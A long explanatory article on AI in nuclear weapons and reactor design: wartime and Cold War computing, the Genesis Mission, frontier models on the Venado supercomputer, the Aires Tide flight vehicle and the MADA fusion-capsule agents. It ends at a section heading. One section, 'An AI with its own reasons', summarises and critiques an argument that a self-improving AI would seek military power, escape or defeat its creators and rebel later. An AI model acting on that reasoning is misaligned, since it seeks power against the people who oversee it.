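# Using AI to Design Weapons and Reactors: Whether It Should Be Done, and the Risks of Delegating the Work

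## Why would anyone ask an AI to design a weapon or a reactor?

Governments have used electronic computers in nuclear weapons work since 1945, when the first general-purpose one ran its first real problem for the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Reactor designers came to rely on similar calculations. Both fields are now beginning to use artificial intelligence. In November 2025, an executive order from President Trump told the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear stockpile, to lead the Genesis Mission, a national programme built around an AI platform for scientific research. The programme covers both nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Seven of the 26 challenges the department published for it concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (July 2026).

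Most of the public argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, read papers and work through mathematics. A model that is given tools and a task with many steps is called an agent. An agent might fill in the settings for a simulation, run it, read the result, then change the settings and run it again, for hours without human input. The simulation is a physics code, a program that uses equations and measured data to predict how a physical system will behave.

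Physics codes can be very slow. An emulator is a model trained on many of a code's past runs to approximate its output quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) reports emulators up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. The document is a strategy of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. An emulator handles one narrow problem and cannot hold a conversation, but the word AI covers both emulators and frontier models, which makes many claims about AI and nuclear weapons hard to interpret.

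Much of the science behind weapons and reactors is dual-use, meaning it serves both civil and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Lawrence Livermore, gave Scientific American the example of particle accelerators. Physicists build them for basic research, but they can also help show how particles inside a weapon behave.

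People often confuse designing a weapon with using it. Design is working out what a weapon is and how to make it, while use is deciding to employ it against a target. One of the Genesis challenges is design work. It calls for an automated system to schedule and steer experiments at a Los Alamos facility that takes x-ray films of imploding mock materials. A system that decided whether to launch a missile would fall under use, and nobody in the US government is proposing one, according to Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University.

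### The case for expecting the request

Why expect a government to bring design problems to a general-purpose machine at all? The argument needs four premises:

1. States place a very high value on better weapons and better reactors.
2. Designing them takes rare experts and a great deal of calculation.
3. States have rivals who want the same things, so holding back looks dangerous.
4. A general-purpose model can do some of the work even though nobody built it for that.

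If all of these hold, somebody in government will ask, whatever the model's developers had in mind.

The value of the bomb is the easiest to document. In 1942 a group at Berkeley used desk calculators to estimate whether an atomic weapon could work. The government's uranium committee used their conclusions to argue that such a weapon could win the war, and recommended that the country commit to building one (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). President Roosevelt approved. Reactors have less dramatic uses, such as generating electricity and propelling submarines, but states have paid heavily for them too.

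Rivalry, or at least the belief in it, is also a long-standing motive. Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, writes that the wartime laboratory fielded two weapon designs in 27 months "in a perceived race against Nazi Germany". Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, but a perceived race is enough to make people hurry. NNSA's strategy lists outpacing competitor nations' programmes among the outcomes it expects from AI, and Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, complain that China's AI companies already work closely with its military while American defence agencies have little ability to use the most powerful models.

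Computers built for other jobs have served weapons designers very well, but we can't tell from that history whether a general-purpose frontier model can do the same with little adaptation. Thuc Hoang, who directs NNSA's simulation office, wrote in her foreword to the 2023 strategy that AI could apply to every part of the nuclear mission, but only if the government invests in re-purposing it.

The argument that states will ask can fail in several places. Law, treaties or a company's contract terms might stop officials from asking, and some scientists have refused such work. Something other than calculation might be holding a programme back. A specialised program might do the job better, in which case officials would use an emulator instead of a frontier model. Even if states do ask a frontier model, the answers might be useless.

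### Punched cards at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory began work in the spring of 1943 with equations that nobody could solve on paper and too little nuclear material to settle matters by experiment, so the theorists relied on arithmetic. The first "computers" there were people, initially about a dozen volunteers. Many were wives of the scientists, and many had degrees in mathematics or science. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into single steps on forms, which they worked through using desk calculators. The group grew to 25, the largest in the theoretical division. In late 1943 it was still struggling to produce neutron calculations on time, and the site didn't have enough housing for a much bigger group.

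The procurement officer, Dana Mitchell, had come from Columbia University, where astronomers calculated the motion of the moon on IBM punched-card machines made for business accounting. Mitchell suggested buying some, and they arrived on 4 April 1944, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021). IBM did not know where its machines were going and could not send a crew, so Richard Feynman and two colleagues started assembling them from wiring diagrams.

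By then the laboratory, which had ordered the machines for calculations on one type of bomb, was shifting its interest to another type that needed different equations. The machines started on the new equations within about a week. This is the oldest evidence for the premise about generality, and it is good evidence. Astronomers had adopted an accounting machine, weapons physicists adopted it from the astronomers, and the physicists then switched it to a second weapon problem before it had done any work on the first.

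The results shaped the design directly. Lewis describes exploratory runs that compared configurations, then detailed modelling of one of them, and then the selection of a design to build. People made each choice, and they also stepped into the calculation very often to catch errors and take over the parts that were too complicated for the machines.

Expertise stayed scarce, though the kind of expertise changed. Naomi Livesay, who designed much of the programming by rewiring plugboards, was one of very few people in the world who knew how to use this equipment for science. The first problem took three months. Then Feynman got permission to tell the soldiers who ran the machines what the work was for, and they found ways to speed it up. The most important was running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours. Archer counts 12 completed problems between April and July 1945,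 against fewer than one a month before. None of the gain came from new hardware, since the last improved machines had gone into service in November 1944.

### ENIAC and the appetite for machines

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. Calculating a single trajectory by hand took 40 hours. The war ended before the machine was ready, and its first job was instead a problem for Los Alamos, which it ran on 10 December 1945, according to the American Physical Society's *December 1945*. The six women who programmed ENIAC did not know what the problem was for, and the program is still classified.

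Historians know in outline what the calculation was. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, describe it as a greatly simplified model of how a fusion weapon ignites. The Los Alamos team took control of ENIAC for several weeks before anyone had declared it fully operational.

A second set of calculations, in 1948, shows more clearly what designers wanted from a computer. They used the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an equation that nobody can solve with a large number of random trials. The program followed one simulated neutron at a time, using random numbers to decide how far it travelled before it hit something and what the collision did, and the machine punched the outcome on a card. After enough of these histories, the statistics approximated the behaviour of the whole system. Designers could then estimate how hypothetical weapons would perform without using up any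 of the country's scarce nuclear material. Haigh and colleagues call this an experimental method inside a simulated and much simplified reality. Neutrons obey the same physics in a reactor core, so from the start the technique could be applied to reactors as well as weapons.

Los Alamos had no electronic computer of its own until 1952, so it borrowed any it could. When two of its scientists heard that a new machine at the National Bureau of Standards was almost working, they went there to commandeer it. Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues (1978) write in *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* that the laboratory tried to double its computing capacity every two years and succeeded from 1952 until about 1970. One type of weapon calculation took several months on punched cards, a few days on the laboratory's first electronic computer, and a few hours on its machines of the late 1970s. Each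 time calculation got faster, the designers asked for more of it, so it was reasonable to expect them to turn to AI.

*Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter on the technical obstacles to the hydrogen bomb, treats computing as only one of several critical problems. Another was the supply of nuclear materials, which the scientists recognised later. Faster computing does not fix a shortage of material. The simplified ENIAC run settled little, and the first successful American test of a thermonuclear bomb came only in 1952. Theorists who spent their days waiting for calculations understandably came to think of calculation as the obstacle. People who build AI models could make the same mistake about weapons programmes now.

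### After 1992

Until the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, its weapon designers could use them to settle disagreements about a design. The laboratories then turned to stockpile stewardship, which means keeping existing warheads safe and reliable without such tests. NNSA's simulation programme exists because of that change. Its physics codes run on some of the most powerful computers in the world, and the agency relies on them to design, certify and qualify the stockpile.

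When testing ended, the weapons laboratories needed more calculation but lost their best source of data for checking it. Ahrens and colleagues note that a machine-learning model may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, while the laboratories have relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited set of old underground tests. They plan to fill the gap with simulated data, but an emulator trained this way can match the simulation code very closely and still repeat its errors. They also doubt that entirely open or commercial tools can protect secret data, and they accept that until the problems of trust are solved, high-stakes decisions will need either AI restricted to validated solutions or a human in the workflow.

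These limits seriously reduce how useful AI can be to a warhead designer, but they give little reason to expect designers to avoid it. The hope in the same document is that AI will let designers explore options that used to require too much computation, and will make the weapons complex more responsive "in designing future warheads".

### One more computer?

Herbert Lin thinks this is less dramatic than it sounds. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American. Computers apply to everything in weapons, so AI does too. He places its uses on a spectrum from benign to stupid, with a grammar checker for a policy memo at one end and a machine in charge of nuclear launches at the other. The Genesis projects fall in between, though the magazine puts one of them, a plan to tighten the handoff between warhead designers and manufacturers, closer to the frightening end.

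History mostly supports Lin's account of the motive. An agency that commandeered half-finished computers in the 1940s wants AI in the 2020s for much the same reasons. That continuity is not very reassuring, and Lin does not claim it is. He warns that many people treat AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, which it cannot do. J. Carson Mark, who once headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, similarly advised people using ordinary computers to work out roughly what the answer should be before running the machine, because flaws in the model, the code or the data are nearly impossible to eliminate. By 1978, Lazarus and colleagues were already saying that people accepted computers so readily that they sometimes forgot this advice.

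Generous and colleagues, writing from Los Alamos in November 2025, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that capable AI undermines the assumptions behind American defence planning, and that the present programme cannot preserve the country's security by itself. They describe two clocks, one marking how fast a country develops its weapons and defences, and the other how fast science gives its adversaries new options. Planning works only while the two run at the same pace. Construction of the first submarine in a new American class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up the science, the forecast behind those plans is already wrong.

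The evidence is a comparison between what AI has achieved and what a sensible analyst would have predicted ten or fifteen years ago. Accuracy on the hardest proteins in a regular structure-prediction contest rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, it would have reached the level of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s. A learned weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until about 2045. Researchers were finding around 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year when an AI system predicted nearly 400,000, though a predicted compound still has to be made.

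All three of these striking numbers come from specialised models, each trained on plentiful data for one kind of problem. They show that learned models can prove a forecast wrong, but they are little evidence of whether a general-purpose model can be used to design weapons, where data are scarce.

Their economic argument bears more directly on frontier models. Six mathematicians, each paid 20,000 dollars a month, might together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code. That idea costs over a million dollars and will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. On those figures, an automated attempt costs less than a dollar and would be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea. The scarce resources would then be computing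 power and energy rather than trained people.

The calculation assumes, as they state openly, that somebody can check an answer easily. A code-breaking algorithm is easy to check because it either breaks the code or does not. A reactor design is much harder, because building a reactor and measuring it is slow and expensive. A new warhead is close to the worst case, because nobody is allowed to detonate one as a test. The argument for mass search is therefore strongest for problems in mathematics and conventional weapons, and weakest for the nuclear designs that most people associate with Los Alamos.

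The paper also acknowledges that it can cite no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, and no theory that predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might find. It proposes running such a search at scale in an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories. The AI office at Los Alamos, itself a national laboratory, helped pay for the paper. The paper's case for urgency rests partly on what it calls a reasonable guess, that adversaries are already running such searches or soon will be. That guess may well be right, but acting on such guesses is also how a perceived race begins.

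### An AI with its own reasons

Turchin and Denkenberger claim in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI able to improve itself would have its own reasons to seek military power, even if no government asked it to.

Turchin and Denkenberger start from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's older idea that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. They argue that if an AI's goal has no limit in space or time, or covers at least the whole Earth, it will sooner or later conflict with the aims of the AI's creators, who can switch it off, and with those of national governments, rival laboratories and any rival AIs. To prevail over them, the AI needs the means to kill opponents or to change their will without negotiating. Turchin and Denkenberger call the drive to acquire those means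 militarization. They think it applies even to an AI with kind intentions, since such an AI would have to protect people from the other ones.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that whether the first superintelligent AI would need weapons depends on how fast it improves and how close its rivals are, although other writers had mostly assumed it would be so far ahead that it would hardly need them. In Turchin and Denkenberger's example, if a thousand teams were on course to succeed at random times within one year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most teams working at the time were not pursuing general intelligence.

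The argument depends heavily on its starting assumption. An AI with a bounded task, such as improving one component by Friday, has much less to gain from defeating rivals. Even when power would be useful for a goal, a particular system may not seek it. That depends on how the system makes choices, which we can learn by studying actual systems. The chapter instead offers historical analogies, including Christian empires and Soviet communism, as examples of benevolent ideas whose followers took up arms. These analogies are suggestive, but they concern people rather than AI systems.

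In the argument about human demand, the motive belongs to a government, and the machine needs none of its own. In Turchin and Denkenberger's argument, the motive belongs to the AI and would remain even if every government renounced weapons research. Evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other. Eighty years of weapons computing show that states will use any machine that can do the calculations, but they don't show what an AI would pursue if left to itself. The two motives also need different remedies. A rule about what officials may request does not restrain a system that acts without a request, and a perfectly obedient model will still help design a warhead if its owner tells it to.

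An AI's pursuit of power could coincide with a military's aims. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that cooperates with its owners to advance faster than one that has to escape from them, and they think the owners most interested in helping an AI gain power over the outside world will probably be militaries. In their scenario, a defence project would give the AI computers, protection and permission, and the AI would have no reason to rebel until much later.

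## What do AI systems now do in weapons laboratories?

The three US weapons laboratories share a classified supercomputer that runs a commercial frontier model, and their engineers have used it to help design a vehicle for flight tests. The government has also published plans to use AI for work much more closely related to the warhead. Almost all of this information comes from the agencies and companies involved, which have good reasons to make the work sound impressive and safe.

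### OpenAI's models on Venado

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Most of the intended uses listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), such as basic science, treating disease and fundamental physics, would suit any large university.

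OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear security programme as work on "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". This description is flattering because it omits that the same laboratories design warheads. The company promised a careful and selective review of use cases, and said that researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. It gave no example of a use that would fail the review.

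Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) was blunter in its announcement the same day, which put national security in the headline and said that Venado would move to a classified network. Staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including the design of new materials, but scientists can't put secret data on an ordinary network. The move would make it possible to use the models with the weapons programme's own data.

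By 28 August 2025, Venado had moved and the model was running. NNSA (2025) named two subjects for Venado: how plutonium ages, and how to ensure that guardrails against biological threats work. Studying plutonium aging is an ordinary part of stockpile stewardship, because warheads stay in service for decades and the plutonium in them changes as it decays.

Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, also mentioned using AI to analyse diagnostic data, optimise experimental designs and improve how facilities run. She was describing the agency's AI work in general, some of which may not involve OpenAI's models. An "experimental design" is a plan for an experiment, so her remark isn't evidence that a model was designing warheads.

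NNSA reported only the installation as complete and described the plutonium and biological work as future work. It published no examples of scientists' questions to the model, the model's answers, or checks of those answers. OpenAI has since signed another memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy, which it announced on the day of a Genesis Mission event at the White House.

### Aires Tide

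The fullest public account of design work concerns Aires Tide, which NNSA (2026) announced in June as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle, not a weapon. Its cone-shaped body is full of sensors that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories regularly fly close copies of their weapons without the nuclear material, but these flights have to fit into the armed services' crowded test schedule. A cheap vehicle of their own would let the laboratories fly more often.

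Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, described the process in an essay for War on the Rocks:

1. Engineers gave the computer specifications for the vehicle and its payloads.
2. A commercial frontier model produced thousands of initial options.
3. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer that is among the fastest in the world, narrowed them down.
4. The engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over repeated rounds.
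5. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.
6. A plant in Albuquerque printed the vehicle's body in metal.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said his team had connected the model to its simulation tools. Suppose an engineer wants a structure that will hold a payload in a certain place without heating up as the vehicle falls through the atmosphere. The model works as an agent, running the simulations, checking and comparing the results, and giving the engineer several options. Turner said this freed engineers from setting up the runs by hand, which he loosely estimated had taken 99% of their time.

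Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that AI tools designed the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put components such as sensors, and helped researchers deal with heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that Livermore's contribution included using AI to optimise the payload. These are real design tasks with many interacting choices, but they are narrower than Williams suggests in writing that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". People decided what the vehicle was for, what it had to carry and which version to build.

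Williams does not name the model. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools, which probably means o3, because Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named o3 as the model on Venado two months before the design work began. The same list includes a computer called "ANATO", apparently a mishearing of Venado.

According to Williams, an industry team spent most of a year loading its model onto Venado so that it would work in a secure environment. If each new model takes close to that long, the laboratories' classified work will usually run on older models than those available to the public.

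### How much faster and cheaper?

NNSA says the process was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing", but its own laboratories and administrator give lower figures. Sandia National Laboratories reports that the teams designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, between October 2025 and March 2026. The process would normally take about two years, so this was slightly less than five times faster. Williams says an ordinary test vehicle costs one to two million dollars and that the saving is "perhaps" tenfold per flight test.

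There may be an innocent explanation, since building a vehicle and flying one are separate costs. Turner told SIGNAL Media that his team could compare the project with data from similar ones. But NNSA's announcement doesn't break down the costs, and all these figures come from people who worked on the project or oversaw it. The safest reading is that the project was several times faster and much cheaper than usual.

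It is harder to say how much of that gain came from AI. The plant printed all the pieces of the body together in less than a week, which avoided the slow work of machining and assembling them one at a time. Printing would have saved time and money whoever had designed the vehicle. The laboratories were also already familiar with the technique. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes a suborbital flight by another metal vehicle printed by the same Kansas City organisation as Aires Tide. To separate the two effects, the laboratories could have had a second team design a vehicle without AI and print it on the same machine. None of their announcements mentions such a comparison.

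Turner also described the difficulty of getting partners at different sites to share design files, a problem that had little to do with engineering. The shapes an AI model proposes are not much help if the people who must print them can't open the files.

The flight tests were modest. In May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles from a high-altitude balloon, from about 32,000 feet, over a US Army proving ground in Utah. NNSA called both tests successful but did not mention that the vehicles were smaller versions of the one it was announcing. Sandia says one was half-scale, and SIGNAL Media reports that the team recovered only one of the two. A drop from that height is also far gentler than a warhead's reentry from space. The tests could show that the small vehicles flew stably and that their sensors worked, but not how the full-size vehicle would survive the conditions it is supposed to measure.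 Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

We would learn little about warheads from even a perfect flight of Aires Tide. Its design poses problems of structure, heat and packing, which ordinary engineering simulations handle well, and designers can test the result by dropping it. NNSA is responsible for the nuclear explosive package, the part of a weapon that produces the detonation, and designers can't test a new one that way.

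Williams nevertheless presents the project as a model for complex systems generally. He wants new weapons quickly for deterrence, and writes that Genesis will be used to improve warhead designs. This plan is not evidence that laboratories already use AI that way. NNSA's announcements about Venado and Aires Tide describe no case in which a frontier model worked on a nuclear explosive package, but such work would be secret, so we can infer very little from the omission.

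### A model the laboratories trained themselves

Commercial models have not been trained on the laboratories' secret data, so they often fall short on questions about NNSA's work, says Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a project he led in which the three laboratories trained a prototype language model together.

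Each laboratory holds data that it can't easily share even with the other two, so they used a method called federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own data, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The laboratories then exchange the weights, average them into a single model, and start the next round of training from that model. After enough rounds, the shared model has learned from all three collections without any laboratory handing over a document.

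The method doesn't guarantee secrecy, because a model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them. The researchers are still working on how to prevent that. Officials at the three laboratories had to sign a memorandum of understanding before anyone could share the weights.

The prototype shows that the laboratories can train one model across three distant sites, which was the difficult and uncertain part of the project. It is unclear how good the model is, because the article includes no test scores and no example of a weapons scientist using it. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, expects the agency to need a permanent ability to train and retrain models on classified data, so the prototype is probably an early version of something larger.

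Other tools do some of the routine work around design but don't design anything themselves. Livermore researchers have built agents that install, troubleshoot and tune programs on supercomputers while people check the important decisions. They have also developed a camera system that uses machine learning to inspect each layer of a 3D-printed part and catch faults before the part leaves the printer.

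### What the Genesis Mission plans

The 26 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, published in February 2026, are proposals. Each sets out a problem, what AI might do about it, and why the department is suited to the job. Seven concern nuclear weapons and national security, and these differ greatly in how close they come to designing a warhead. The table starts with the closest.

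| Challenge | What the AI would do | Connection to warhead design |
|---|---|---|
| Design and production | Adjust weapon designs and manufacturing plans together, in a continuous loop | Direct: the designs themselves would change |
| Experimental capacity | Schedule experiments, steer them as they run, and combine the measurements with simulations | Close: designers rely on these measurements to check their physics codes |
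| Historic nuclear data | Turn paper records of old tests and research into datasets that simulations can use | Close: it would supply data about earlier designs |
| Streamlining production | Draft safety analyses and work plans for hazardous facilities, and run large sets of simulations | Indirect: it would mostly affect how fast plants can work |
| Attribution | Trace nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source | Indirect: analysts reason backwards from debris to a device |
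| Threat response | Combine sensor readings, simulations and intelligence during an emergency | Distant |
| Proliferation | Search satellite images and other data for signs of secret weapons work | Distant |

Scientific American found the design and production challenge the closest to frightening. The department wants a joint simulation in which agents improve a weapon's design and its manufacturing process at the same time, so that new weapons can be delivered with a fraction of the usual time and cost. The plan calls for a human in the loop and auditable controls, but does not specify which decisions the human would make.

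The archive project may matter more to designers than its title suggests. The United States has eight decades of nuclear records, many of them on paper or photographs that computers can't search. The department wants AI to reconstruct shapes from old drawings, convert them into a form that a simulation can run, and link them to the results of past tests. That would partly relieve the shortage of real measurements that limits machine learning in this field. Lin told Scientific American there was no doubt "interesting stuff in there they haven't found". Digitising the archive will make old tests easier to learn from, but it can't add new ones.

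Nuclear attribution is dual-use, even though its stated purpose is protective. It is meant to identify who was responsible for a nuclear explosion or for loose nuclear material, and so to deter anyone who hopes to stay anonymous. But part of the plan is to reconstruct the device from what it left behind, which takes much of the same physics as designing one.

NEI Magazine counted only three challenges concerned with weapons development and deterrence, presumably because it left out those about detecting or responding to other people's weapons. The department lists an eighth challenge separately from the seven, on materials for "strategic deterrence". It covers the discovery and testing of materials for the nuclear weapons complex, so it is more closely related to warheads than emergency response is.

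The plans moved closer to weapons design in July 2026, when the administration brought in other agencies and the list of challenges grew to 33. One addition is called "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems". According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), NNSA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear components.

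The revised list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, explains how agents would turn a set of requirements into settings for a simulation. They would build the mesh, the grid of small cells into which a physics code divides an object, and adapt it as the design changed. They would propose the tests likely to yield the most information, then sort the results so that experts saw the important ones first. Engineers and physicists would monitor and steer the work through a coordinating program that kept a record of design choices. The department hopes to cut the development of both components and full weapon systems from years to months.

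This is roughly the Aires Tide process, except that the products are actual weapons. The February challenges on the archive, experiments, design and production, and safety paperwork are no longer listed separately. A single broad challenge now includes much of what they covered, and the department commits there to keeping weapon professionals responsible for "high-consequence technical judgment".

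The Defense Department is on track to commit more than 200 million dollars to Genesis in the 2026 fiscal year and more than 1.3 billion in the next, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Those sums cover the department's whole contribution, so they can't be read as the budget for designing weapons with AI. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said it was particularly interested in quantum computing and in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real objects.

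### A local group's objections

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory on behalf of nearby communities, worries less about what AI might design than about safety in the buildings where people do the work. An AI tool might rely on outdated records, miss a hazard, or summarise a safety rule wrongly in a confident tone. In a facility that handles radioactive material and high explosives, such an error could determine what protective equipment a worker wears. The group also expects pressure to run more experiments than staffing, maintenance and waste handling can support.

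The group reports no accident caused by AI, so its warning is about what could happen. The warning is reasonable, and the department's February document supports it better than anything the group cites. In that document, the department describes existing safety rules at hazardous facilities as mostly well intended but "no longer compatible with the urgency" of weapons production, and proposes to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. It also promises full audit logs, tests of the AI's output and expert oversight. These would help if the experts had time to use them, but a department that adopts AI because reviews are too slow will be tempted to hurry the experts who review the AI's work.

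The group also complains about secrecy. Residents can challenge the laboratory only through documents such as environmental reviews and safety analyses. If those documents come to depend on classified data, proprietary software and a model's internal output, outsiders will find them much harder to question. The group asks for clear standards on when staff may use AI, independent checks, a record of uncertainty, and someone to hold accountable when AI-assisted advice is wrong.

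The group's argument from Livermore's budget is weaker. About 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and the group concludes that most of the laboratory's AI work must be related to weapons too. But a laboratory need not divide its AI projects in proportion to its budget. Livermore is to lead ten of the first Genesis projects, and the subjects it lists for them include biology, fusion energy and quantum technologies, with no mention of warheads. The group replies that such projects can strengthen the staff, computers and facilities that also serve the weapons programme. That is true, and it would be easier to judge if the laboratory published what each project costs and which facilities it will use, as the group asks. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American asked them for comment on the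 programme.

### Conventional weapons and other countries

For conventional weapons, the July challenge is a statement of intent and gives no example of a component that AI has already designed. The only bottleneck it singles out is large metal castings and forgings, so the planners are evidently worried about manufacturing as well as design. AI might find shapes that are easier to cast, but it can't increase the number of foundries.

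Still, the Aires Tide method should transfer more easily to conventional weapons than to nuclear ones. Designing a missile body involves similar problems of heat and stress, and a military can test-fire the finished missile. If AI does shorten weapons development soon, it is more likely to do so for conventional weapons.

The department justifies the July challenge by citing "adversaries' clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development". It names no country there and describes no foreign project. Generous and colleagues complained about the close ties between Chinese AI companies and China's military, but those ties could involve a great deal of weapons design or none. We cannot tell from American documents like these what Britain, China, Russia or France are doing with AI in their weapons laboratories. Each has warheads to maintain and so has a motive to try it, but we would need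 evidence from the countries themselves to know whether any of them has, and how far it has got.

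## What do AI systems now do in reactor and fusion research?

Reactor and fusion researchers publish much more about their AI systems than weapons designers do, so we can see how some of these systems work. AI systems in this field do, or may soon do, four jobs in which errors would cause different kinds of harm: searching for designs, running simulations, preparing licensing documents and controlling a plant.

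A design search looks for shapes, sizes or materials that meet a goal. Lawrence Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) does this for the small fuel capsules that powerful lasers crush in fusion experiments. If MADA proposed a bad capsule and nobody noticed, the likely result would be a wasted experiment at a facility that can run only a limited number.

To simulate a reactor, engineers must first copy numbers from piping diagrams, material tables and old reports into a file that the physics code can read. A mistake in this file can make the reactor look safer than it is. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that writes these files for SAM, a code that models how heat and coolant move through a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, uses SAM.

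The main example of AI drafting licensing documents is a tool from the company Everstar that wrote 208 pages of a reactor application in a day. A subtle error in such a document might lead the regulator to approve a plant with a hazard that nobody had understood.

The use of AI to control nuclear plants is mostly still at the planning stage. Prometheus, a Genesis Mission project led by Idaho National Laboratory, includes work on AI that would monitor a running reactor, detect anomalies and recommend actions to its operators. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), which tests models on the exam that human operators take, warns that a single wrong recommendation about procedure could have severe consequences. Simulations and reviewers can catch a bad design before it hurts anyone, but only the operator and the plant's safety systems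 can catch a bad instruction in a control room, and they may have only minutes to do so.

### How MADA designs a fusion capsule

At the National Ignition Facility in Livermore, lasers heat the inside of a small container until it fills with x-rays. The x-rays blast away the outer layer of a capsule of hydrogen fuel, which sends shockwaves inward and compresses the fuel. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, fusion there heats the fuel around it and the burn spreads. Physicists call this ignition, and the facility has achieved it. Designers must choose the capsule's layers, the amount of fuel and the timing of the x-rays, and each choice affects the others.

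Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, built MADA on frontier reasoning models and divided the work among four agents:

- The planning agent takes a request in plain English, splits it into tasks and passes them to the other agents.
- The design agent works backwards from the goal to settings that might achieve it. It picks the range to explore, studies the results and proposes what to try next.
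- The simulation agent writes the settings into the input file of MARBL, the physics code.
- The job agent submits the runs to a supercomputer, monitors them and restarts any that fail.

Each agent can use only a short list of tools, because the team found this more reliable than letting the agents write and run arbitrary code. People can also read the messages between the agents.

A run of the physics code takes around five minutes, which is too slow for testing thousands of ideas. MADA can therefore train an emulator, which the team calls Professor. For a problem with five adjustable settings, the training data comes from about 3,000 simulations, each with a different combination of settings. Each simulation produces images of how density, pressure and other quantities change inside the capsule over time, as well as curves for the fuel's temperature and compression. The emulator is a neural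 network that learns to predict these images from the settings alone. Training takes about an hour on four processors, and each prediction then takes about two millionths of a second.

In the main demonstration, the AI agent chose 20 combinations of settings, got the emulator's prediction for each, and examined the plots as images. It then reasoned about which choices had helped and chose 20 more. Each plot included a line marking the temperature and compression at which the fuel should ignite. No capsule in the first round reached that line, but by the ninth round all 20 were past it.

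The agent therefore needed only 180 predictions to reach simulated ignition, though it relied on 3,000 simulations run beforehand. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional optimisation program would also have succeeded. They prefer the agent because a user can describe a goal in words, change it partway through and discuss the reasons for a choice. This helps because designers rarely have one obvious number to maximise. For example, the capsule predicted to release the most energy may fail if its inputs change slightly.

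Shachar and colleagues say they designed capsules in simulation and did not test one in an experiment. The nine rounds ran on the emulator, not directly on the physics code. Before using MADA to plan real experiments, the team would have to calibrate it to measured data, estimate its uncertainty, allow for known differences between the code and reality, and validate the predictions. They also call MADA a first step towards AI control systems for fusion power plants, but designing a capsule in simulation falls far short of running a plant.

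### One day at Oak Ridge

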